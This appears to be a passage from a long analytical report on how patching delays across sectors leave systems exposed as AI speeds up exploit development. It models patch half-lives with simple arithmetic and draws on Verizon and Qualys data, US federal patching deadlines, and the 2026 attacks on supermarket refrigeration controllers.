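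One reason is that attackers usually need only one way in. Exploits were the most common starting point for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, at 32%. Others began with methods such as phone calls that tricked employees. Britain's NCSC found that the autumn's AI-assisted attacks also relied mostly on ordinary weaknesses. Criminals who can already get into more networks than they can rob gain little from more exploits.

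Public exploit code is an imperfect test, though, because serious attackers often write their own. About a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware gangs used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, and more than half were first discovered as zero-days under active attack. Exploit-writing skill may well have been scarce for these groups, and they would gain the most from a model that can write exploits.

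The PaperCut campaign suggests that attackers were limited by time, but that they spent much of it on the work after the break-in. One attacker using AI agents to do the work got into hundreds of organisations in two days, then left most of them alone. Chauvin treats such intrusions as a separate bottleneck and expects AI to ease it too, which would expose small organisations that were never worth a skilled criminal's time. If that happens, the number of victims per flaw could rise steeply while the number of flaws under attack hardly changes, and a count like VulnCheck's would not show the increase.

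Attack counts therefore understate how fast the supply of usable flaws has grown. Attackers now have, or could have within hours, many exploits they haven't yet found a use for. VulnCheck's figures for the second half of 2026 will be the first to cover a period when capable models were widely available. If attackers again exploit about 200 flaws within a month of publication, a shortage of exploits was probably never what held them back.

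## From patch to running systems

An AI model can turn a patch into an exploit within hours, while organisations often need weeks or months to finish installing the patch. Some programs update themselves, but administrators have to update much of the software that organisations run. They must find the affected machines, check that the patch won't break anything and schedule the installation.

### Why patches wait

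Many organisations don't know which of their machines a flaw affects. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, many US federal agencies, including some large departments, have small security teams and incomplete knowledge of the equipment they own.

Flaws in shared components are especially hard to trace. Ul Haq, Wang and Allison (2025), in *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central*, examined about four million releases in the main public store of Java components. Only 1% had a known flaw of their own, but another 46.8% relied on a component that did. Many of those releases are probably safe because they never run the flawed part of the component, but somebody has to check. An unpatched component led to the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which exposed the personal information of millions of people.

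Owners may also have to wait for their suppliers to adopt the fix for a shared component. Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *The Attack of the Clones*, found that when popular desktop programs shared a flaw, their patches came out a median of 11 days apart, and as many as 118. Open-source projects have the same problem. Przymus and colleagues traced 22,700 flaws, which needed repairs in nearly three projects each, on average. About a fifth of those repairs took more than 150 days. The true delay is longer, because the sample left out repairs that took more than a year.

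Administrators test patches because some cause problems. *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (Schell, 2026) gives two recent examples. The September Windows updates broke Always On VPN, which connects staff laptops to their company's network, and Microsoft confirmed a fix only in late October. The October updates left some Windows 11 users unable to turn Smart App Control, a security feature, on or off.

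The best-known failure of this kind came in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update changed detection rules rather than patching a flaw, but it installed itself on customers' machines around the world within minutes, and administrators fear that automatic patching could cause similar crashes.

Even a patch that works may require downtime. To fix PHP2Shell, an administrator has to replace the PHP software, stop the web server and start it again. Without the restart, the flawed code keeps running from memory.

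Some software no longer gets patches. Schell notes that companies often install the last update for a discontinued program, intend to remove the program later, and forget. Any flaw found after that update stays open until the company removes the program.

### How fast patches spread

Nappa and colleagues provide the historical baseline. They followed 1,593 flaws in ten common desktop programs, using five years of data from 8.4 million computers. Developers released patches for 92% of the flaws within 30 days of disclosure, according to a summary in Przymus and colleagues, but users were much slower to install them. When an exploit came out, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch. The data are more than a decade old, but the gap between writing a patch and installing it remains.

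Company networks looked no better a few years later. The research firm Cyentia Institute and the software maker Kenna Security studied them in a series called *Prioritization to Prediction*, and found in 2019 that the typical organisation closed about one in ten of its open flaws each month. If that share stayed constant, half of the flaws would still be open after six and a half months. In their 2020 volume, the time taken to close half of the flaws ranged from 36 days for Windows computers to 369 days for network appliances such as routers.

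The best recent figures come from the *Data Breach Investigations Report*, published yearly by the telecoms company Verizon. They cover flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited. These are the flaws organisations have the strongest reason to fix quickly. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* gives the 2026 results, which cover more than 13,000 organisations, and GreyNoise gives the previous year's. Much of the data comes from Qualys, a company that scans its customers' networks for flaws. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes Qualys's contribution of more than a billion repair records over four years.

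| Data | Unit counted | Share fixed | Median time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon 2025, edge devices | one flaw across a whole organisation | 54% | 32 days |
| Verizon 2025, all exploited flaws | one flaw across a whole organisation | 38% | 38 days |
| Verizon 2026, all exploited flaws | one flaw across a whole organisation | 26% | 43 days |
| Qualys, 2025 | one flaw on one machine | 65% by day 28 | 9 days |

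(Edge devices are machines such as firewalls that connect an internal network to the internet.)

The Verizon and Qualys figures differ so much mainly because they count different units. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 machines with the same flaw and patches 990 of them in a week. Verizon would count the flaw as unfixed, while Qualys would count 99% of the work as done. Verizon's measure is more useful for judging the risk from an attacker who needs a single way into a particular organisation, and Qualys's for estimating how many machines a mass attack could reach.

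Verizon's 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing. If they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, 43 days can't be the time it took to fix half of them. Qualys's nine days has the same limitation, since it runs from detection to closure and some cases never close.

The slowdown may also be smaller than reported. Verizon's 2026 report compares its 43 days with "last year's 32 days", a rise of a third. But GreyNoise attributes the 32 days to edge devices and gives 38 days for all exploited flaws. The sentence from the 2025 report that ASIS International quotes is also about edge devices. Unless Verizon recalculated the earlier figure, the comparable rise is five days, from 38 to 43. The fall in the share of flaws fixed, from 38% to 26%, is stronger evidence that organisations are falling behind, because both percentages cover the same kind of flaw.

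Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports less patching than Qualys does. Tenable, another scanning company that contributed data, grouped exploited flaws by type of product and found that in nearly every group more than half of the affected machines were still unpatched. Development tools had the highest unpatched share. An average across product groups gives a little-used tool as much weight as Windows, which may explain part of the difference.

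### Medians, means and half-lives

People who repeat these figures often misstate what they measure. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes Verizon's median as a "mean time to full resolution", and GreyNoise calls the 32-day median an average.

The difference matters because a few very slow repairs raise the mean a lot but hardly affect the median. Ul Haq and colleagues report that most patches for Java components came within about 150 days, while the average was around 1,700. (They count from the release of the flawed version, so these times also include years in which nobody knew of the flaw.) The mean and median differ even without a long tail. If the same fraction of the remaining machines gets the patch each day, the mean wait is 1.44 times the median, or half-life (the half-life divided by the natural logarithm of 2). A half-life of 30 days therefore means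 an average wait of 43 days, which matches Verizon's median only by coincidence.

### The exposure curve

Two numbers describe most of what happens after a patch comes out: how fast the patchable machines get it, and how many machines never will. If E(t) is the share of affected systems still exposed t days after the patch,

E(t) = u + (1 − u) × 2^(−t/H)

where u is the unpatchable share and H is the half-life among the machines that can be patched. With u at 10%, the curve gives:

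| Half-life | Exposed after 90 days | Exposed after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21% | 10% |
| 180 days | 74% | 32% |

With the shorter half-life, almost all the machines still exposed after a year are unpatchable, so faster patching would barely reduce the number exposed by then. With the longer half-life, most of the machines still exposed could have been patched.

The first days after a patch matter most against a fast attacker. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker started work four days after the patch. With a 30-day half-life, 92% of the machines would still have been exposed by then. Even with a three-day half-life, 46% would have been.

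Qualys's data allow an estimate of both numbers for flaws that attackers are known to use. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before, and the share eventually levelled off at 9%, or roughly 47 million cases. If u is 9%, an H of about 15.5 days reproduces the 35%. This is probably close to the best that organisations can do at present, because Qualys's customers pay for scanning and the flaws on CISA's list get priority. For ordinary flaws, Cyentia's figure of one in ten fixed per month implies a half-life of about 200 days, so the 180 days in the example is realistic.

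Patching is fastest at first and then slows, because organisations deal with the easy machines early, so a curve with a single half-life is a simplification. According to Verizon's report, as quoted by runZero, a company that sells tools for finding machines on a network, the best organisations fixed 30 to 40% of cases in the first week after detection. A half-life that fits the later weeks will understate that early progress and make the middle of the curve look better than it is.

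Log4Shell shows how easily people misjudge which systems will stay vulnerable. This flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in a huge number of Java programs, became public in December 2021. In 2022, a US government review board warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Two years after disclosure, the security company Veracode scanned about 38,000 applications and found that 38% still used a version of Log4j with a known flaw, but only 2.8% used one open to Log4Shell. Most of the rest ran an older version that had received no support since 2015. The share of applications still exposed to a famous flaw can therefore be quite small, while old software with less famous flaws stays in use.

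### More patches at the same speed

With a half-life of 30 days, a flaw stays open for 43.3 days on average on a machine that gets every patch in the end. Little's law then gives the number of open flaws:

50 flaws a year × 43.3 ÷ 365 ≈ 6 open at any time

500 flaws a year × 43.3 ÷ 365 ≈ 59 open at any time

The administrator in the second case patches as promptly as the one in the first but has ten times as many open flaws. The half-life would have to fall to three days to bring the number of open flaws back to six.

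Flaws that are never patched make it worse because they accumulate. If 10% of machines never get a given patch, 50 flaws a year leave the average machine with five more permanent flaws each year, and 500 leave it with 50 more. In a sector that starts with none, the average machine would have about 103 open flaws after a year at 500 flaws a year, nearly half of them permanent.

Microsoft's releases show that a tenfold increase in fixes is realistic. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, reports that the company fixed 1,093 vulnerabilities on its monthly release day in November 2026 and 1,407 in October's release, up from an average of around 100 a month a year earlier. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find so many.

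More fixes from Microsoft don't mean proportionally more work for administrators, because Windows updates are cumulative and one monthly installation can fix a hundred flaws or a thousand. A larger update won't necessarily lengthen the half-life, though it may need more testing. But each day of delay now leaves more than ten times as many known flaws open to an attacker who studies the patch.

So far attackers haven't used most of these flaws. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 Microsoft flaws up to 30 November, 4.7 times the 2025 figure, but found only 21 marked as exploited, compared with 23 the year before. The count comes from a small news outlet, but it fits the wider evidence that the share of flaws under attack has been falling. If that continues, the example's figure of 59 open flaws overstates the danger, because it counts the flaws an attacker could use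 rather than those attackers do use.

Organisations were falling behind on patching before this year's surge. The median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's list to patch in 2025, up from 11. Among Qualys's customers, the number of cases (one flaw on one machine) rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit, and Verizon's report suggests that the data may show a maximum speed for the process, which it calls a "speed of light".

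Qualys's own numbers don't support a fixed limit on the amount of work, though. In the first of the four years, customers had closed about 38 million of the 68.7 million cases by day 28. In 2025 they had closed about 343 million by the same point, nine times as many. Part of that growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines, or from single updates that close several cases at once, but the volume of repairs clearly can grow. The share that organisations fix in the first week has hardly changed, and by the exposure curve that share determines how many machines are still open to an attacker when an exploit arrives within hours.

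All of these curves end in 2025. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) points out that its data predate the latest AI models. Nobody has yet published a comparable curve for the autumn of 2026, when monthly patch counts passed a thousand.

### Federal deadlines

The US government has responded by giving its agencies less time to fix vulnerabilities. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaces two older directives. One reason CISA gave is that AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack. Agencies have to start meeting the directive's deadlines on 7 December. TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* compares the shortest deadline, three days, with the 14 days agencies had before.

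A federal agency has three days to patch a flaw when attackers are already using it, the affected machine faces the internet, and the attack either can be automated or gives total control of the machine. If the attack gives total control, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in. If the attack can't be automated and gives only partial control, the agency has two weeks. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* lists limits of 14 or 60 days for lower-risk flaws.

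The directive speeds up a small part of the work by letting agencies postpone most of it. According to Paubox, CISA tested the rules on one large agency's flaws and found that only 1% needed fixing within three days, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Those could stay open for months. This is sensible as long as attackers use few flaws and CISA hears about them quickly. But a flaw joins CISA's list only after someone has seen an attack, so the approach works badly if AI lets attackers exploit any unpatched flaw they find.

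Qualys's customers closed 63.7 million cases in 2025 before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than in 2024. But the total number of cases grew faster, so the share closed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

CISA was already setting different deadlines for different flaws in the autumn. On 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had two days left to deal with PHP2Shell. That deadline fell eight days after the patch came out and one day after GreyNoise's sensors recorded the first successful attack. Greig (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* that agencies had until the end of November to deal with an exploited Outlook flaw that Microsoft patched on 10 November. The Outlook attack depends on persuading someone to open a file, so it is harder to carry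 out on a large scale.

It is unclear whether agencies will meet the three-day deadline. CISA officials say agencies can, and have promised to help those that struggle. But the earlier directive didn't penalise agencies that missed their deadlines. The new directive doesn't bind private companies, although CISA encourages them to follow it.

### Automatic and AI-run patching

Automatic updates have a better record than deadlines. Nappa and colleagues found that programs that updated themselves were patched significantly faster than those that relied on the user. Browsers now update themselves by default, so Mozilla's move to roughly weekly releases shortens the wait for most Firefox users with no effort on their part. Automatic updates suit a browser, which a user can restart in seconds, much better than a database that a hospital or factory needs all day.

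Abbasi proposes that company networks use software that confirms a flaw is present on a machine and then fixes it without a person's approval. Tenable also recommends AI agents for organising repairs. Abbasi's company and Tenable both sell such products, but neither provides measurements of how quickly customers who already patch this way install fixes. The idea is plausible for steps that involve searching and checking, such as finding affected machines, reading a supplier's instructions and testing an update on a copy of the system. AI can do little about machines that have no patch available or can't be taken out of service.

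Automatic patching can also turn one bad update into thousands of failures, as CrowdStrike's did. The usual precaution is to install an update on a small group of machines first and continue only if they keep working. If this test takes two days, every exposure window grows by two days, which matters little to an organisation with a half-life of 30 days but a lot to one trying to reach three days.

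### When patching is too slow

Organisations can also close an exposure window without a patch. These measures, called mitigation, include switching off the flawed feature, blocking the attack with a filter in front of the server (as Cloudflare's filter did at least once in the PaperCut campaign), and disconnecting the machine from the internet.

The gain can be large because mitigation avoids most of the delays in testing and downtime. Suppose a machine faces 500 serious flaws a year with a 30-day half-life, and filters block attacks on 90% of those flaws within two days. The average window falls from 43 days to about six:

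0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 43.3 ≈ 6.1 days

The machine then has about eight usable flaws open at any time instead of 59, although its administrator installs patches no faster. These figures are invented, and 90% is optimistic for a filter, because filters recognise particular forms of an attack and an attacker with an AI model can easily try others. Filters aimed at one flaw also give little protection against zero-days, because someone has to know about the flaw first.

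More general barriers work even when the flaw is unknown. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust, quoted by SecurityWeek, criticises the federal directive for concentrating on individual flaws. He recommends removing access rights that accounts don't need, so that an attacker who breaks into one machine can't go much further. BeyondTrust sells tools that do this, but the argument has independent support. Verizon found that 31% of breaches in its data began with an exploited flaw, and runZero points out that the other 69% began some other way. Limits on access also help against those breaches, which patches don't prevent.

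Machines that can't be patched have to be replaced or protected by mitigation for as long as they stay in use. Mitigation can also mean that an organisation loses the service it was trying to protect. Under the federal directive, an agency that can't patch a high-risk device within three days has to disconnect it, and Cybersecurity Dive warns that some agencies could lose critical systems while they wait for a supplier to finish the patch.

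## Which sectors lag longest

Firefox users now get fixes about once a week and hardly notice them, while some supermarkets depend on refrigeration controllers that went off sale in 2016 and will never get another fix. Four things explain most of the difference between sectors: the patch half-life, the share of equipment that no longer gets updates, how long owners keep equipment, and whether rules or the need for constant operation stop them updating it. The patching figures from Verizon and Qualys combine organisations from different sectors, so any ranking of sectors must rely partly on individual cases.

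### Software that updates itself

Cloud services and browsers get fixes to users fastest. A company that runs its software on its own servers installs a fix once for all its customers, and browsers update themselves. Companies like these sometimes catch a flaw before release, so no user is exposed. Google, for example, used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and it was fixed before the flawed code was released (Murphy and Stone, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025).

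This protection covers only the provider's own software. Murphy and Stone point out that many customers also run programs they wrote themselves, which the provider doesn't patch.

Phones and personal computers come next. They update themselves too, but users can put off the restart, and a fix for a phone's chip has to pass through the phone's maker first. In Cyentia's 2020 study, companies patched their Windows computers about ten times as fast as their network appliances. Once the maker ends support, a phone or computer keeps working but gets no more patches.

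### Large firms, banks and government

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) sorts defenders by their resources. Major banks, defence contractors and big technology companies can pay for skilled teams that watch for attacks around the clock. They are also the most likely to use a scanning service like Qualys, whose customers patch comparatively fast.

Even a wealthy company can miss a vulnerable machine. On 6 March 2017 the Apache project announced a serious flaw in Struts, a component for building web applications. Equifax circulated the warning and finished patching within days but missed one old web application. According to Murphy and Stone, Chinese state attackers broke in through that application on 13 May, 68 days after the announcement. Equifax didn't detect the intrusion and shut the application down until 30 July, and the attackers took records on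 about 148 million Americans.

Years before the attack, an audit found eight weaknesses in how Equifax handled patches. The auditors recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of equipment, but Equifax had adopted neither when it was attacked.

Government has similar problems and less money. Murphy and Stone partly blame weak management and internal politics for the damaging breach at the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. CISA's new patching deadlines don't apply to state, local and tribal governments, which, according to Lohn, manage much of the country's critical infrastructure.

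### Hospitals and the wait for approval

The best-known case of slow patching in hospitals is WannaCry, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that spread in May 2017. It used EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had kept secret until hackers leaked it. Microsoft had released a patch 59 days earlier, but the worm still disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals. Worldwide, it infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone.

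The 81 trusts are weak evidence that hospitals patch more slowly than other organisations. With a half-life of 30 days, 26% of machines would still have been unpatched after 59 days. With a half-life of 200 days, roughly the pace Cyentia found at typical organisations, 82% would have been. A worm can enter through one unpatched machine and attack the rest from inside, so a hospital with hundreds of computers would have been at risk at either rate. The worm would probably have hit more trusts if Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, hadn't found a way to limit the damage.

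Medical devices set hospitals apart. The maker of a scanner or an infusion pump tests its hardware and software together, and a regulator clears the combination for use on patients. A hospital that installs a Windows patch on a scanner's computer by itself could change how the scanner behaves and lose the maker's support, so it usually waits for the maker to test the patch. US regulators generally don't require a new review for a change that only fixes a security flaw, so much of the wait in the US is presumably for the maker's tests.

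Suppose, with invented figures, that a device maker takes 90 days to approve each patch, and the hospital then installs it on half of the remaining devices every 30 days. The approval step raises the average wait from 43 days to 133. At 50 flaws a year, the average device has about 18 open flaws at any time instead of six, though the hospital's own staff work as fast as before.

### Plants that can't stop

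In power stations, refineries and water works, operators often can't restart a control computer without interrupting the process it controls. They save updates for planned maintenance shutdowns. If a plant shuts down every Y years, a patch that comes out at a random time waits Y/2 years on average:

open flaws = new flaws per year × Y/2

A plant that has 50 new flaws a year and can patch only during shutdowns has an average of 25 unpatched flaws if it shuts down every year and 75 if it shuts down every three years. Writing patches faster does not change these numbers, because the wait depends entirely on the shutdown schedule.

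Suppliers can add to the delay. After the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, people could update web servers and browsers quickly. But many industrial control systems had the flawed OpenSSL library built in, and their owners had to wait for each maker to rebuild the device's software with the fixed version and test it. Murphy and Stone write that this took weeks, or never happened where the maker had gone out of business. Chauvin says that critical infrastructure devices rarely get updates and that some older ones can't be updated at all.

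Such plants therefore depend on keeping their control systems out of attackers' reach. Anthropic's offer of separate disclosure timelines for software that is hard to update also helps by keeping the details of a flaw secret for longer, unless an attacker finds the same flaw independently.

### Freezers at 50 degrees

The longest recently documented delays are in refrigeration. On 11 October 2026 attackers took over the controllers in about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets and forced fridges and freezers to defrost. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Of extreme gravity'* that some units reached 50°C and several stores had fires. The chains lost food worth tens of millions of euros.

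On 2 November attackers shut down or reprogrammed equipment at at least 115 supermarkets in seven other countries. The same night, either they or other attackers reached cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service. Move the Needle's *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (2026) lists smaller victims, including at least 17 businesses in the Netherlands, some of them butchers and neighbourhood shops. A butcher near Antwerp estimated losing €15,000 of meat.

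Many of the controllers came from the Danish company Danfoss. Its AK-SC 355 went out of production in 2016, and its AK-SM 800 reached end of life in 2021. In its October 2025 newsletter, *Cool Update*, Danfoss announced that it would end all service for these and other old models. It also described attacks in 2022 on 16 supermarkets in Russia and 40 stores in Israel that used the AK-SM 800. Owners therefore had several years of warning, and attackers did not need modern AI to break into this equipment.

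Owners of the newer AK-SM 800A could install patches, but most apparently didn't. Danfoss fixed three flaws in that model in March and August 2025. About a year later, a researcher at the security company Claroty showed how to combine two of them to turn off the cooling while the display showed false temperatures. Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices, found that on the day of the French attack, 74% of the Danfoss control panels it could see in France ran software older than the version that fixed all three flaws (Poireault, 2026, *France*). The shares in Poland, Romania and Belgium were slightly higher.

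With 74% of controllers still exposed after 14 months, the exposure curve gives a half-life of 32 months, assuming every controller could take the patch. If half of them could not (an invented share), the half-life of the rest would be about 13 months. Qualys's customers had a half-life of roughly two weeks for flaws known to be under attack. The half-life for refrigeration controllers in general may be shorter than these estimates, because an owner who leaves a controller open to the internet is probably also careless about updates.

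Danfoss hasn't confirmed how the attackers got in. It said the systems hit in the Netherlands were on insecure networks and still had their default passwords, so some attackers may not have needed to exploit a software flaw, in which case patching wouldn't have protected those shops.

### Why makers stop

A manufacturer paid once for a controller earns nothing from fixing it ten years later. Danfoss also gave a legal reason, writing in a newsletter that new European legislation would oblige it to maintain security updates for any old product it continued to service. In its April notice *Integración de nuevos productos con el sistema AK-SM 800 ya existente* (2026), the company acknowledges that the retired models still run at many sites. It says that any update would make it legally responsible for bringing them up to current security standards, which it considers technically impossible.

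The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reads the bloc's Cyber Resilience Act differently, at least on the duty to fix flaws. *EU cyber law won’t force fixes for fridge controllers* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that makers don't have to fix products whose support has ended, or any product placed on the market before 11 December 2027. Makers only have to report attacks on these products. This weakens Danfoss's explanation, though the company also cited other rules and standards, and a lawyer might still advise it that changing an old product is riskier than leaving it alone.

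From December 2027, the Act will require manufacturers to state a support period that reflects how long a product should last. This should shorten exposure in the long run, but it does nothing for equipment already installed. The last orders for the AK-SC 355 closed in October 2016, and attackers were attacking the model in October 2026. If a controller sold just before December 2027 lasts as long, it could still be running in 2037, and the Act would never have required its maker to fix it.

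Replacing old controllers is costly and disruptive, Martin notes, and a new one isn't necessarily safe. On 20 November Danfoss disclosed a critical flaw in the current models that lets an attacker corrupt the device's memory without logging in. As of 5 December, Danfoss had planned a fix but not released it.

The number of Danfoss control panels visible online in France fell from 1,825 on 11 October to 537 three days later, a drop of 71%. At that rate, the number halves in less than two days. Outdated and patched versions disappeared at about the same rate, so Censys concluded that owners were taking their controllers off the internet instead of patching them.

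In other countries, where the attack was only a news story, the number fell by 17%, from 1,166 to 966. (Poireault dates the lower figure to 11 October, but subtracting France from Censys's total of 2,991 for that day leaves 1,166.) Less than three weeks later, attackers struck in Belgium, the Netherlands, Romania and four other countries. This second wave was smaller, possibly in part because more owners had disconnected their controllers by then.

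Routers, cameras and other connected devices have the same weaknesses. They are cheap, their owners rarely maintain them, and their makers stop supporting them long before they break. Cyentia's half-life for network appliances covers only companies that run scanners, so home routers probably stay unpatched longer.

### Software nobody maintains

Chauvin notes that many systems still run software that its developers have abandoned. A version of Log4j that lost support in 2015, for example, was still common in 2023. Anyone may write a fix for abandoned open-source software, and AI makes that easier, but somebody also has to tell users about the fix and persuade them to install it.

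In the 1,000-flaw model, the defender of abandoned software repairs nothing. Better tools for both sides then help only attackers, and the number of usable flaws falls only when owners stop using the program. Murphy and Stone thought in 2025 that AI was much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. If that has changed, replacing an abandoned component could become much cheaper.

The table ranks the sectors from quickest to slowest. A dash means none of the works named so far gives a figure, though somebody may well have measured it.

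| Sector | Patching speed | Unsupported or never patched | How long owners keep it | What holds up updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services and browsers | faster where programs update themselves (Nappa and colleagues) | – | – | customers' own programs (Murphy and Stone) |
| Phones and personal computers | half-life 36 days, Windows in companies (Cyentia) | – | – | phone makers must pass on chip makers' fixes (Willis) |
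| Large firms and banks | median 9 days per machine, exploited flaws (Qualys) | 9% of cases stay open (Qualys) | – | testing for faulty updates (Schell) |
| Government | 3-day limit for the worst flaws, US federal agencies (CISA) | – | – | small teams, incomplete inventories (Cybersecurity Dive) |
| Schools and small organisations | 32% of UK businesses have a two-week policy (Murphy and Stone) | – | – | too little money for security staff (Lohn) |
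| Hospitals and medical devices | – | – | – | makers' tests (general practice, no measured delay) |
| Industrial control | – | some devices can't take updates (Chauvin) | – | built-in components wait for suppliers (Murphy and Stone) |
| Routers, cameras and other embedded devices | half-life 369 days, network appliances (Cyentia); 74% of visible French controllers unpatched after 14 months (Poireault) | most Danfoss controllers hit in France (Canelakes) | at least 10 years after the last sale (Martin) | makers end service (Danfoss) |
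| Software with no maintainer | no patches to install | all of it | at least 8 years after support ended, Log4j (Veracode) | nobody writes a fix (Chauvin) |

The ranking is much more certain at its ends than in the middle. The figures for firms and government were measured differently, and Qualys's customers probably patch better than the average firm. A well-run hospital may patch its office computers faster than a badly run bank does. The ranking also hides differences within each sector, since a bank may patch its website quickly but forget the controller that runs its air conditioning.

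### Too small to attack

Schools and small organisations use much the same computers as everyone else but, as Lohn writes, can't afford large security teams or the most talented people. Being unattractive targets used to make up for this. But schools were about half of the 395 victims GreyNoise identified in the PaperCut campaign of August and September 2026.

Murphy and Stone predicted something like this in August 2025. They call organisations with old software, few security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge organizations". Writers on AI and security often ask whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Murphy and Stone object that asking this means assuming defenders will use the new tools, as Google does, when most organisations won't.

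The argument starts from the claim that weak defences used to be a fairly sensible risk. The evidence cited is a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Companies tend to spend heavily on security only after an attack, which suggests that managers had thought an attack unlikely or cheap. The survey may make small firms look worse than they are, since a shop with three laptops that update themselves is reasonably safe without a written policy.

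The next premise is that the bet paid off because attackers had too few skilled people, who were needed to choose targets, adapt the exploit and move through the victim's network. Many people with those skills could earn a good living in legal jobs, and those who attacked risked arrest. Attackers therefore left most vulnerable organisations alone. This fits the evidence from 2025, when attackers ignored most flaws that had freely available exploit code.

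Murphy and Stone argue that AI removes each of these limits. An attacker can hand the work to AI agents, a beginner can get instructions at every step, and attacks lose the personal habits that help investigators identify who is behind them. The PaperCut campaign strongly supports the claim about labour but gives less support to the one about anonymity, since GreyNoise still found clues to the attacker's language.

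AI also makes attacks faster, so organisations that only catch up with today's good practice will still be too slow. Stone or Murphy (the paper says only "one of the authors") had already used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from the public description and the software's record of changes. The PaperCut attack and Mythos Preview's exploits have since greatly strengthened this evidence, which might have seemed slight support for a general claim in 2025.

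The conclusion depends most on the final premise, that the defences of these organisations will not improve in time. Murphy and Stone give three reasons:

- Security staff are scarce. If attacks rise everywhere at once, many organisations will try to hire the same people.
- Old systems take years to modernise. Equifax had been trying for two years before its breach, and a breach is therefore only the start of the repairs.
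- Much of the damage falls on others. A company that leaks its customers' passwords rarely pays for what thieves do with them, so it has too little reason to prevent the leak.

Murphy and Stone accept that AI will help defenders. A tool that lists a company's machines automatically would probably have found Equifax's forgotten application. But every company's network is different, so each has to pay to fit such a tool to its own systems, and a company that can't staff its security team is unlikely to manage this soon. Murphy and Stone also thought that writing fixes faster would help little because software makers already fixed flaws on time, citing Project Zero's figure of 96.9%. That is no longer true given the backlogs of 2026, and small organisations now have to wait for suppliers who are themselves behind.

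### Whether small victims are worth robbing

One objection is that a cheap break-in is worth nothing to a criminal who can't turn it into money. The expected profit from attacking one organisation is roughly

profit = s × (R − m) − c

where c is the cost of the attempt, s is the chance that the victim pays, R is the payment, and m is the cost of collecting it, such as negotiating a ransom and laundering the money. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of small victims would pay $5,000 and that collecting costs $1,000. An attempt is then worth $80 on average. A person who spends $200 of working time on each attempt loses money, while one who spends $10 on AI agents makes $70 a time. But if collecting costs $5,000, no attempt pays, however cheap it is.

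Past attacks support the objection to some extent. The PaperCut attacker did little with most of the networks after breaking in. WannaCry's operators received about $250,000, roughly a dollar per infected computer.

The objection applies only to what attackers earn, though, and victims can lose far more. WannaCry's victims lost about 16,000 times as much as the attackers received. Some attackers also aren't after money. Besides criminals, Lohn lists governments, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and disgruntled insiders. By late October, whoever overheated the French freezers had not claimed responsibility, and destroyed food has no resale value.

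Chauvin thinks many small organisations may always have been profitable to attack, but attackers short of time went for the richest targets first. If so, cheap labour is enough to let criminals profit from schools and shops, without a new way to make money from them. Chauvin expects AI-run intrusions to raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people perhaps tenfold or more, but this is a guess with no calculation behind it.

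Attacks may also have been rare in the past because attackers held back to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone doubt this restraint would last. As more people become able to attack, it is less likely that they will all hold back, and even careful attackers misjudge the effects. The gang behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, said afterwards that it hadn't meant to cause widespread shortages.

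### Letting someone else patch

A better objection is that small organisations can use services that somebody else runs instead of improving their own defences. When a school moves its email and files to a large provider, the provider's engineers install the patches, usually before the school has heard of the flaw. This is also the cheapest way to deal with the shortage of staff, because one skilled team can protect thousands of customers. Murphy and Stone agree that some of the leading companies' spending benefits their customers in this way.

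How much hosted services help depends on which systems an organisation still runs on site. PaperCut's victims had to install the patch on their own servers, and a hosted email service does nothing to protect a school's door locks, heating or canteen freezers. These devices often belong to the sectors at the bottom of the ranking, so a small organisation can have excellent protection for its documents and almost none for its equipment.

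Outsourcing the work also makes the organisation dependent on how well its supplier does it. The attackers who hit the French blood service got in through remote-monitoring software from its refrigeration supplier, Coolworld. Staff caught the temperature changes quickly, and the service lost no blood.

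## Putting the stages together: how long the window lasts

Forecasts of when attackers will lose their advantage range from the end of 2027 to never. Most include no arithmetic, and some actually predict something else, such as when attackers will get good tools. Adding up the stages gives a rough estimate of how long the advantage lasts in each sector, and the differences between sectors explain much of the disagreement between forecasters.

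### What forecasters expect

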